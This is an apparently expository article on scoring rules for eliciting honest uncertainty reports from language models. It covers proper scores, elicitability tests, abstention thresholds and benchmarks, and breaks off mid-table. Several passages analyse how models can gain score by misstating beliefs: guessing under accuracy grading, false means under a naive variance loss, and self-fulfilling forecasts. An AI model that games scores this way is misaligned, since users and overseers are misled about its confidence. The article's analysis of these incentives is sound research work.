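# Which Honest Reports of Uncertainty a Scoring Rule Can Elicit from a Model

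## Scores, beliefs and honest reports

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a statement of uncertainty once the truth is known. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists later used them to elicit people's private probability estimates. Researchers now also use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to state how sure they are of an answer. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a program samples outputs from the model, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The formula therefore affects which statements of uncertainty the model learns to make. Some formulas give the model its best score when it states exactly the uncertainty it has, while others give it a better score for misstating that uncertainty. For certain kinds of statement, no formula makes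 an honest report the highest-scoring one.

### One question, five possible answers

Suppose someone asks a model what year a bridge opened. Given the model's information, 1931 has a 60% chance of being right, 1932 has a 25% chance, and other years share the remaining 15%. The model could answer "1931" without qualification, abstain, answer "1931" and add that it is 60% confident, hedge in words ("probably 1931"), or list both 1931 and 1932.

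Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for the correct year and 0 for anything else. The flat answer earns 0.6 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. The answers with "60%" or "probably" attached also earn 0.6 if the grader ignores the qualification, and less if the grader sometimes treats a qualified answer as no answer. The list earns 0 if the grader requires a single year. (If the grader accepts lists, longer lists score higher.) When a single year is required, no response beats the flat answer, and this would still be true if the model's best candidate had a 30% or 95% chance of being right.

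Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe this as the standard reward for training models to reason. They point out that it treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and an abstention like an error. Most public tests work the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed popular leaderboards and found only one evaluation, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty.

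### Reports, outcomes, beliefs and scores

The *report* is what the model outputs about its uncertainty, which may be an abstention, a confidence, an interval or a full set of probabilities. The *outcome* is what someone later observes and uses for scoring, such as the true year or whether the answer was correct. The *score* is the number the model receives for that report once the outcome is known, and higher is better. A *loss* is a score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use scores in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) use losses in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, as they say most recent papers do.

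A model's *belief* is the set of probabilities that best predict the outcome given the information the model can act on. The term does not imply that the model has an inner life. If the model answers many questions on which its information is equally good, and its best answer is right 60% of the time, its belief in each of those answers is 0.6. The year the bridge opened is fixed, so in one sense the answer "1931" has a probability of either 0 or 1 of being correct. Damani and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that a predictor with limited information or computing power may still be uncertain.

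S(r, y) is the score of report r when the outcome is y. The expected score of r under a belief is the average of S(r, y) over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the belief gives them. A score is *proper* if, whatever the belief, no report has a higher expected score than the belief itself. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score.

In training, it matters whether a score is strictly proper or merely proper. Border observes in *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant score is proper, but it gives a model no incentive to be honest because every output gets the same score. Right-or-wrong grading has a milder version of this defect. Gneiting and Raftery analyse it as the zero-one score, which gives 1 when the outcome that the report ranks as most likely occurs. A report with the true probabilities for the bridge and a report with 100%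 on 1931 both rank 1931 first, so both have an expected score of 0.6. Training on this score therefore doesn't favour the true probabilities over the overconfident report.

### Why the Brier score works and the absolute gap does not

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that does reward them. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system", which meant forecasting something other than what they expected because it would score better. (The word has nearly the opposite sense when people say that a model hedges with "probably".)

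Let the model answer "1931" with a confidence r between 0 and 1, and code the outcome as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is minus the squared gap between r and the outcome. The arithmetic is easier to follow as a loss. A model that says 0.6 loses 0.4² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong. At a belief of 0.6 the average is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

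A model that says 0.9 loses only 0.01 when it is right, but 0.81 when it is wrong:

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

The same holds for every belief p and every report r, because the expected loss rearranges into two parts:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the second part depends on the report. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Understating a belief raises the expected score as much as overstating it by the same amount, so reporting 0.3 at a belief of 0.6 also gives an expected score of 0.33.

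The first part, p(1 − p), is the loss due to the model's uncertainty. It is 0.24 at a belief of 0.6, 0.09 at 0.9 and zero at certainty, and a model can lower it only by getting better information or making better use of what it has. Brier illustrated this with ten actual rain forecasts, using a version of the formula that counts the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately and so doubles the loss. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have given an average loss of 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have given 0.44. The real forecasts, which varied with the weather, had an average loss of 0.19.

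This proof holds the answer fixed and varies only the confidence. A model that also chooses its answer could pick one that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, so a reward for both answers and confidences needs another term.

The square is essential. Suppose the loss were the plain distance between the confidence and the outcome. The expected loss would then be

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p − (2p − 1)r.

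At a belief of 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 − 0.2r, which falls as r rises. It is 0.48 for the honest report, 0.42 for a report of 0.9, and 0.40, the minimum, for a report of 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it, while at exactly one half all reports have the same expected penalty. A model that learned to minimize this penalty perfectly would report certainty about everything it found more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery discuss essentially this score as the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster placed on what happened. They reject it as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

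The log score, the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score but far harsher on false certainty. These are the expected losses for all three at a belief of 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Brier loss | Absolute gap | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | **0.24** | 0.48 | **0.67** |
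| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | **0.40** | infinite |

### The general form of a proper score

The Brier and log scores belong to one large family. Take a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every tangent to such a graph lies on or below it. When the model reports r, draw the tangent to G at r. Pay the model the height of that line at 1 if its answer was right and the height at 0 if it was wrong:

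S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the tangent at r. A model with belief p that reports r has an expected score of G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height of that tangent at p. Since no tangent rises above the curve, the expected score is at most G(p), and reporting p achieves this maximum. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, only reporting p achieves it.

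For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). The tangent at 0.9 has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so its height at 0.6 is −0.09 − 0.24 = −0.33, which is the expected score worked out above for reporting 0.9 while believing 0.6. For the log score, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Conversely, Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild regularity condition, every proper score has this form, for any number of outcomes and for numerical outcomes too. The proof for the yes-or-no case is short. A fixed report gets a fixed score for each outcome, so its expected score is a straight line in p. Under a proper score, the honest report's line is the highest at each p, so the curve of honest expected scores is the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex. The absolute gap fails this test. The line for a report of 0.6 has slope 0.2, while the curve of honest expected scores has slope 0.4 at that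 point, so the line cuts through the curve instead of touching it from below. The zero-one score passes, but its G is the larger of p and 1 − p, which consists of two straight pieces, so all reports along one piece share a tangent and get the same expected score.

The theorem took half a century to reach this form. Border finds Brier's argument for propriety hard to follow, and the minimum score Brier stated in 1950 applies to a forecaster who repeats one forecast on every occasion. I. J. Good proved the log score proper in 1952. John McCarthy stated the convex-function result without a proof in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler proved it in 1971. That same year, Leonard Savage published a paper that made proper scores a foundation for the theory of personal probability. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 treatment covers general outcome spaces.

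A designer can choose from infinitely many proper scores. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a commentary that reprints much of the last section of Savage's paper, quotes his remark that there are as many as there are convex functions. Savage added that an ideal respondent would answer all of them identically, so any reason to prefer one must come from the ways in which real respondents fall short. The choice also affects evaluation, since Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. These points apply to reports that state the whole belief. Whether any score can elicit an honest report of only one feature of the belief, such as the most likely year, is a separate question.

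### What "honest" means, and three assumptions

In this theory, a report is honest if it equals the belief, whatever the motive. An honest report need not be right. Someone who is 60% confident in 1931 and reports 60% is honest even if the bridge opened in 1932. Honesty also differs from calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidences and observed frequencies. A forecaster who said 30% on all ten of Brier's occasions would have been perfectly calibrated, since it rained on three of them. But if that forecaster could tell likely wet periods from likely dry ones, the constant 30% would not have been honest.

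A strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy under three assumptions, and the rest of the theory depends on them.

The first assumption is that the model maximises its expected score. Border states this explicitly for human experts. Savage doubted that it would hold when the stakes were large. In the passages that Sono reprints, he says that large payments encourage careful thought but also push experts to adjust their reports away from what they believe, because the value of money to a person is not proportional to the amount. Damani and colleagues' training objective is an average reward, which fits the assumption in principle, although a training algorithm can depart from it. Even a small change to the objective matters. Suppose the model were rewarded only when its Brier loss was 0.05 or less. At a belief of 0.6, the honest report would never earn the reward, since its loss would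 be at least 0.16, while a stated confidence of 0.78 or more would earn it whenever the answer was right.

Second, someone has to observe the outcome. Savage gave the example of a geologist advising an oil company on where to drill. If the company drills only where the geologist is optimistic, nobody tests the pessimistic reports, so the company cannot base payment for them on results. Savage thought this problem was everywhere, and mentioned surgery that was never attempted and a student who was never admitted to college. For a language model, the observation usually comes from a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. When the grader errs, the model is still scored on how well it predicted the grader's verdict.

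Third, the report must not change the outcome. The proof for the Brier score held p fixed while r varied, but a model's forecast of a bank run can change the chance of a run if depositors read it. If the model reports 50%, the chance of a run is 50% and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports 95%, depositors panic, the chance of a run becomes 95%, and the expected loss is about 0.05. Each report matches the probability it produces, but the model scores better with the one that makes a run more likely.

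## How to test whether a report can be elicited

The Brier and log scores reward a model for reporting its full belief about an outcome. A designer often wants only a summary of that belief, such as a best guess, a bad-case figure, or one number for how unsure the model is. Each of these is a *property*, a rule that assigns a value to every possible belief. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, call a property *elicitable* if some score makes its true value the only best report, whatever the belief. Many useful properties are not elicitable, and a designer can often show this with a few lines of arithmetic before trying any scores.

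Suppose a model forecasts how many days late a repair will finish, and it gives a 60% chance to 0 days and a 40% chance to 10 days. The mean is 4 and the median is 0. If the loss is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, reporting 4 gives an expected loss of 24 and reporting 0 gives 40, so the model does best by reporting the mean. If the loss is the absolute gap, reporting 4 gives an expected loss of 4.8 and reporting 0 gives 4, so the model does best by reporting the median.

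This also explains why the absolute gap between confidence and outcome fails as a score. The designer wants a probability, but with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, the score elicits the median, which is 1 whenever the belief is above one half. Gneiting (2012) warns in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that comparing forecasts by such error measures can lead to "grossly misguided inferences" unless the measure matches the property the forecasters had to report.

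### The mixture test

A mixture of two beliefs is a weighted average of the probabilities they give to each outcome. For example, an even mixture of certainty about 0 days and certainty about 10 days gives each outcome a 50% chance.

Let E(r, p) be the expected score of report r under belief p. It is linear in the belief, as in the yes-or-no case, so if m is a mixture with weight λ on p and 1 − λ on q, then

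E(r, m) = λE(r, p) + (1 − λ)E(r, q).

Suppose r is the only best report under both p and q. Any other report has a lower expected score than r under both, so its weighted average is also lower. Therefore, r is also the only best report under m.

If a property is elicitable and two beliefs give it the same value, every mixture of them must give it that value too. Statisticians call this condition *convex level sets*, where a level set is the group of beliefs that share a value. Frongillo and Kash credit it to Kent Osband, who wrote about it in 1985. If even one mixture of two beliefs with the same value has a different value, no score can elicit the property.

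### Which properties pass

The mean passes the test because if two beliefs both have a mean of 4, so does every mixture of them. The squared difference between the report and the outcome elicits the mean. Quantiles also pass. The 90% quantile is the number that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. If two beliefs both put 90% of their probability at or below 12 days, so do their mixtures. A loss of 0.1 for each day the report is too high and 0.9 for each day it is too low elicits this quantile. Raising the report slightly adds 0.1 per day to the loss if the outcome is below the report and reduces it by 0.9 per day if the outcome is above. The expected changes cancel when the outcome has a 90% chance of being below the report.

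The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, fails this test. A forecast that is certain of 0 days and one that is certain of 10 days both have a variance of 0, but an equal mixture of the two has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. Any score that makes 0 the best report for both forecasts also makes it the best report for the mixture. Training a model on such a score would reward it for reporting a variance of 0 when it thought 0 and 10 days were equally likely.

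The probability of the top answer also fails when the model reports it without naming the answer. On a question with two possible answers, the beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both give a top probability of 0.9, but their even mixture, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.5. So no score can make "90% sure", with no answer named, the single best report exactly when it is true.

Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a belief is, fails on the same pair. It is about 0.47 bits for each of the two beliefs and 1 bit for the mixture. In all three cases, mixing two beliefs that point to different answers creates uncertainty that neither belief had. Frongillo and Kash prove a general version of this for the lowest expected loss that a forecaster can achieve under a belief. For any loss, if two beliefs have different best reports, this lowest loss is higher under a mixture than the weighted average of its values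 under the two beliefs. The variance is the lowest expected squared loss, entropy is the lowest expected log loss, and one minus the top probability is the lowest expected error rate under right-or-wrong grading.

The result of the test depends on which beliefs the model might hold. If the designer knows that every belief has a mean of 5, the variance is the expected value of (outcome − 5)², and a squared loss between the report and (outcome − 5)² elicits it. The counterexample above no longer applies, because neither of its two certain beliefs has a mean of 5. A designer should therefore test with beliefs that could occur in training.

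### When passing is not enough

A property that fails the test cannot be elicited, but passing does not always guarantee that a property can be. Ingo Steinwart and colleagues proved in 2014 that passing is sufficient when the property's value is a single number and certain regularity conditions hold (reported in Brehmer and Gneiting, *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, 2020). Frongillo and Kash stress that such results require the property to change continuously with the belief.

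Without continuity, a report can pass the mixture test and still not be elicitable. An example is the mode of a continuous distribution, the point where its density is highest. It passes the test because if two densities both peak at 3, so does any mixture of them. But Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring rule can elicit it.

Suppose a score is bounded, the mode is at 3, and reporting 3 has a higher expected score than reporting 8. If we move a little probability into a thin enough spike at 8, then 8 becomes the mode, however little probability the spike contains. Because the score is bounded, moving a little probability changes expected scores only a little. With a small enough spike, reporting 3 therefore still has a higher expected score than reporting 8, so the score fails to elicit the new mode.

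Right-or-wrong grading doesn't solve this problem. A report has zero probability of exactly matching a continuous outcome, so every report would score zero on average. If the grader accepts any report within, say, half a day of the outcome, the best report is the centre of the one-day band most likely to contain the outcome, which need not be the mode. When the outcomes form a finite list, right-or-wrong grading does elicit the most likely one.

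Even with a finite list, a rule for breaking ties can make a property impossible to elicit. Suppose the designer wants the more likely of two years, and the earlier one if they are tied. As the belief shifts gradually from 1931 to 1932, the difference between the expected scores of the two reports changes linearly, so it passes through zero. At that point both reports score equally well, but only one is correct under the designer's rule. Brehmer and Gneiting turn this argument into a second test, under which a property is not elicitable if the correct value jumps from one report to another along a line of mixtures and exactly one of the two is correct at every point.

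The usual solution is to accept either report at a tie and require only that the reports with the best expected score be exactly the correct ones. Quantiles need the same allowance. If a belief puts half its probability on 0 days and half on 10, every number from 0 to 10 is a median. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020) show that a score can elicit some correct quantile in such cases, but that requiring the lowest one generally makes the property non-elicitable.

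### When the model chooses from a menu

Sometimes the model must choose from a fixed menu of reports, and the designer decides which beliefs should lead to which report. Under belief p, report r is at least as good as report r′ when E(r, p) − E(r′, p) is zero or more. This difference is linear in p, so it divides the space of beliefs along a flat boundary, which is a point if there are two outcomes, a line if there are three, and a plane if there are four. The beliefs for which r is at least as good as every other report must therefore form a convex region with flat sides.

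With a yes-or-no outcome, a belief is a single probability and the regions must be intervals. A menu that assigns "clear-cut" to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and "open" to the rest, fails because 5% and 95% mix to 50%. By contrast, any division into intervals works. Suppose a model has to place the chance that its answer is right in one of three bands:

| Report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score at belief p |
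|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 | −0.5 | p − 0.5 |
| Above 80% | 0.7 | −1.3 | 2p − 1.3 |

The first two expected scores are equal at p = 0.5, and the last two are equal at p = 0.8, so each report is best in its own band. The choice between answering and skipping a question is a simpler menu of this type, with only one threshold. Frongillo and Kash analyse it in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012).

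With three or more outcomes, flat-sided regions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a model forecasts sun, rain or snow, and should name an outcome only if its probability exceeds 40%, and otherwise report "none". If the designer wants the model to name the most likely outcome above 40%, the designer can give a score of 0.6 if the named outcome happens, −0.4 if it doesn't, and 0 for "none". Naming sun then has an expected score of P(sun) − 0.4, and the same formula holds for rain and snow.

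Suppose the designer wants to favour rain over sun, snow over rain, and sun over snow. When sun and rain are both above 40%, the model should name sun only if sun exceeds 40% by more than twice as much as rain does. The same rule applies to rain against snow and to snow against sun. All four regions are still convex and flat-sided, so they pass the mixture test, but no score produces them.

The proof starts with the expected score for naming sun minus the expected score for reporting "none". This difference is linear in the belief and must be zero on the border between the two reports, where P(sun) is 40%. It must therefore equal a × (P(sun) − 0.4) for some positive number a. The corresponding differences are b × (P(rain) − 0.4) for rain and c × (P(snow) − 0.4) for snow. On the border between sun and rain, where sun's excess over 40% is twice rain's, the two reports must have equal expected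 scores, so b = 2a. The other two borders require c = 2b and a = 2c, so a = 8a, which is impossible for a positive number.

Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham found the full condition for finite menus in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (2009). Treat each belief as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities. A property with finitely many values is elicitable exactly when its regions form a *power diagram*. This means that the designer can give each report r a point s and a weight w such that every belief p belongs to the report with the smallest value of

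|p − s|² − w,

where |p − s| is the distance between the two points. If all the weights are equal, each belief simply goes to the report with the nearest point.

The condition works because |p − s|² − w expands to |p|² − 2s·p + |s|² − w, where s·p is the sum of the products of the coordinates. The term |p|² is the same for every report, so the report with the smallest total has the largest value of 2s·p − |s|² + w. This expression is linear in the belief p, and it equals the expected score if the report receives 2s(y) − |s|² + w when outcome y happens, where s(y) is the coordinate of s for that outcome.

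In *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017) reduce the search for the points and weights to a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The program takes the boundaries between regions as input, determines whether the menu is elicitable, and, if it is, returns points and weights from which the scores follow. The designer must first describe each region by linear inequalities, which Borgwardt and Frongillo note can be hard if the regions come in another form.

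### Asking for more numbers

A property that fails on its own may still be computable from properties that pass. The variance equals the average of the squared outcome, called the second moment, minus the square of the mean. Both the mean and the second moment are averages, so a designer can elicit them together with the loss

(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)²

and compute the variance as r₂ − r₁². The two certainties that defeated the variance now have different reports, (0, 0) and (10, 100), while their even mixture has (5, 50) and a variance of 50 − 25 = 25.

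The model can also state its mean and variance directly, as long as the program converts them to moments before scoring. A more obvious scheme is to score the stated mean m against the outcome and the stated variance v against the squared distance from that mean, with the loss

(m − y)² + (v − (y − m)²)².

This fails because the model can choose a false mean that makes the squared distance easier to predict. Suppose it believes there is an 80% chance of a 0-day delay and a 20% chance of a 10-day delay. The true mean is 2 and the variance is 16, and reporting them gives an expected loss of 592. If the model instead reports a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, the squared distance is 25 for either outcome, and the expected loss drops to 25. Under the loss on moments, the same false report has an expected loss 909 higher than the honest one.

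Frongillo and Kash give a general method for pairing a choice with an estimate of how well it will do. Let X(a, y) be a score for some choice a, such as 1 if a named answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model reports both a and a number r, its estimate of the average score that a will earn. Take a strictly convex function g that is also strictly increasing, and pay the model

g(r) + g′(r)(X(a, y) − r).

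This uses the same tangent construction as proper scores, so if the choice a has an expected score of x, the model does best to report r = x, which gives an average score of g(x). Since g is increasing, the model does best overall to make the choice with the largest x and report that x truthfully. If X grades answers as right or wrong, the probability of the top answer can be elicited as long as the model also names that answer. If X is minus the squared gap between the choice and the outcome, the model's best choice is the mean and its best report is minus the variance.

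Frongillo and Kash took the idea from work on *expected shortfall*, a measure that banks use for large losses. At the 10% level, it is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. It fails the mixture test. A certain loss of 10 has an expected shortfall of 10. So does a 5% chance of losing 20 and otherwise losing nothing, because half of the worst tenth loses 20 and the other half loses nothing. An even mixture of the two has a 2.5% chance of losing 20 and a 50% chance of losing 10. A quarter of its worst tenth loses 20 and the rest loses 10, so its expected shortfall is 12.5 rather than 10.

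Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that expected shortfall is elicitable jointly with a quantile, here the 90% quantile of the loss. The expected shortfall is the smallest value, over all numbers z, of z plus ten times the average amount by which the loss exceeds z, counting losses below z as no excess. The total reaches this minimum when z is the 90% quantile. The quantile is therefore the best choice and the expected shortfall is its expected result, the pairing the general method requires. In the example, the 90% quantile is 10 for the certain loss and 0 for the gamble, so the joint reports differ.

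A designer can sometimes make a report elicitable by changing what the scorer observes. If the scorer observes two independent outcomes from the same distribution, half the squared difference between them equals the variance on average, so a squared loss against that quantity elicits the variance alone. The mixture test doesn't apply, because with two outcomes the expected score is no longer linear in the belief. This method could work for a program's random running time, because a tester can run the program twice, but not for the year a bridge opens, because the bridge opens only once.

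### How many numbers a property needs

The *elicitation complexity* of a property is the smallest number of values a model must give in an elicitable report for the designer to be able to compute the property. Lambert, David Pennock and Shoham introduced the idea in 2008, and Frongillo and Kash generalized it. The reports must be restricted in some way, because one real number could in principle encode an entire distribution in its digits. Frongillo and Kash mainly allow reports that can be checked with a set of equations, one for each number reported. For the mean, the outcome minus the report must average to zero. They adjust the equation requirement slightly for properties that include a choice from a finite list, such as the top answer.

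| Property | Elicitable alone | Numbers needed | A report that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | 1 | The mean |
| 90% quantile | Yes | 1 | The quantile |
| Square of the mean | No | 1 | The mean |
| Variance | No | 2 | Mean and second moment |
| Expected shortfall | No | 2 | Expected shortfall and a quantile |
| Probability of the top answer | No | 2 | The answer and its probability |
| Entropy over n answers | No | n − 1 | The whole belief |

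A property that fails the test can still be easy to obtain. For example, the square of the mean is 1 if the model is certain the outcome will be −1, and also 1 if it is certain the outcome will be 1. An even mixture of those two distributions has a mean of 0, so its squared mean is 0, and the property is therefore not elicitable. But the designer can ask for the mean and square it.

Entropy, by contrast, can be computed from an elicitable report only if every belief has its own report. Suppose two different beliefs led to the same report. By the mixture test, their mixtures would also lead to that report, so they would all have the same entropy. But entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different beliefs with equal entropy always has higher entropy than either. For a question with 100 possible answers, the report therefore needs 99 numbers, since the last probability follows from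 the others.

Eliciting the probability of the top answer takes only two reported numbers, however many answers there are. The 2008 definition gave a count of n − 1 for n answers, because it required each number in the report to be elicitable separately. The lower count is usually the relevant one for a designer, since a score can depend on the whole report at once.

### The test as a procedure

1. Decide what outcome the scorer will observe, and write the property as a function of the model's belief about that outcome. If this is impossible, as it is for a second-order belief when there is only one outcome to score, no score will elicit the property.
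2. Look for two beliefs that share a value and have a mixture with a different value. Try certainties first, then beliefs that swap the probabilities of two answers. If such a pair exists among the beliefs the model could hold, go to step 5.
3. If the report is a single number that varies continuously with the belief, passing step 2 is enough under the usual regularity conditions. If the number can jump, check whether both values are acceptable at the point where it jumps. Even then, look for a score or a proof before relying on it, because the mode of a continuous distribution passes the mixture test and still fails.
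4. If the report comes from a finite menu, write each region as a set of linear inequalities and run Borgwardt and Frongillo's linear program. If it finds a solution, use the resulting points and weights to set the scores.
5. If the property fails, find a set of elicitable values that determines it, score the model on those values jointly, and compute the property from its report.

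## Rewarding a model for abstaining

The simplest useful menu lets a model either answer a question or abstain. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error, and d for a rejection, where d is between 0 and 1. If the most likely label has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for classifying is 1 − p, so rejecting is better whenever p is below 1 − d.

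The same rule works as a score for a language model. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L).

This t is the abstention threshold, and Chow's rejection cost d equals 1 − t. For the bridge question, where the model gives 1931 a 60% chance, the best response depends on the penalty:

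| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering "1931" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3 | Abstain |

A designer who dislikes negative scores can give credit for abstaining instead. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering scores p on average, so it is better than abstaining when p exceeds t, the same threshold as before. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier scores, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), which is −L, for an error. Neither step changes which response scores best, so a penalty of 3 and a credit of 0.75 create the same incentive. In general, if a correct answer scores a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, the threshold is (b − c)/(a − c).

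The two versions differ in scale. When t is 0.9 and the model's belief is 0.6, answering scores on average 0.3 points less than abstaining under the credit version and 3 points less under the penalty version. Comparisons between thresholds can therefore look quite different in the two versions.

### What the score elicits

Under this score, a model does best to give its most likely answer if that answer's probability exceeds t, and to abstain otherwise. Its decision to answer therefore reveals only whether its confidence in that answer exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a model gives the same response whether its confidence is 0.76 or 0.99. A model may abstain because it thinks two years are about equally likely or because it has no idea, so abstaining is not in itself a claim of ignorance.

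Asking the same question at several thresholds narrows the range in which the model's belief could lie. If a model follows the rule, answers at 0.5 and abstains at 0.75, its belief is between those two numbers. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that proper scores for a stated confidence are mixtures of such threshold scores, apart from scaling and a term that depends only on whether the answer is correct.

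### Abstention rules that no score can produce

A designer can't always choose L so that a model abstains when the entropy of its belief is too high. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the designer wants the model to answer if the entropy is at most 0.8 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) and abstain otherwise. The model should then answer A if its belief is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which has an entropy of 0.67, and abstain if its belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which has an entropy of 0.95. But A has a 60% chance of being right in both cases, so answering A has the same expected score under both beliefs. No choice of L can therefore make answering better under the first belief and abstaining better under the second.

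Making the score also depend on which wrong answer the model gave and which answer was right doesn't help. The belief (0.6, 0, 0.4) also has an entropy of 0.67, so the designer wants A there too. An even mixture of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). By the mixture test, A would have to be the only best report for that belief, but the designer wants an abstention. Also, the beliefs with an entropy of 0.8 form a curve, but the boundaries between reports have to be flat.

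This problem doesn't arise when there are only two possible answers, because the entropy then depends only on the probability of the top answer. If there are more than two, the designer can elicit the model's probability for every answer and use a program to determine whether to abstain.

A scoring rule also cannot elicit abstention exactly when the two leading answers are close. Suppose the model should abstain if they are within 20 percentage points of each other. The beliefs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both call for abstaining, but their average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where the first answer leads by 25 points and the model should answer.

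A score can treat some errors as worse than others. If a model loses 9 points for overstating a lift's capacity and 1 point for understating it, it should answer when the probability of being right exceeds the probability of understating plus nine times the probability of overstating, so the boundary between answering and abstaining is linear in these probabilities.

Another common target is accuracy on the questions the model chooses to answer. Suppose the designer wants as many answers as possible, provided that at least 90% of them are right on average. If the model is certain of eight answers and has a 50% chance on each of two others, it can answer all ten and expect nine to be right. If it instead has a 90% chance on each of the eight, answering even one of the other two would lower its expected accuracy to 86%, so it should abstain on both.

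The model's belief about each coin flip is the same in both sets, so a score computed one question at a time has the same best response in both and cannot enforce the target. The best policy within each set is still a threshold, but its value depends on the mix of questions. A designer can estimate the threshold from a sample and use it as t, but must estimate it again when the questions change. Setting t to 0.9 instead would keep expected accuracy above 90% for a model that knows its chance of being right on each question, but the model would then skip the coin flips even in the first set.

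Scoring the set as a whole creates a different incentive. If the model earns a bonus whenever at least 90% of its answers are right, it should skip both coin flips in the first set. Answering only the eight questions it is certain about guarantees the bonus, while answering all ten would lose it a quarter of the time.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set L to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why models still produce confident falsehoods. They extend the result from the bridge question to any belief, proving that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading. Better models will not remove this incentive, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will remain unanswerable.

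Developers use test results to choose training data, methods and models, so the incentive affects models even if nobody trains directly on the test. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5 mini on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −0.56 points per question and GPT-5 mini scores −0.05. Any penalty above about 0.08 reverses the accuracy ranking.

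A survey of ten evaluations from four leaderboards found that only WildBench gave any credit for uncertainty. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix real software problems and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a broken fix. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore calls for changes to the main accuracy tests, since adding a few tests of uncertainty would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

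Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a simple consistency check against false answers. In this check, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it:

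| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | L = 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
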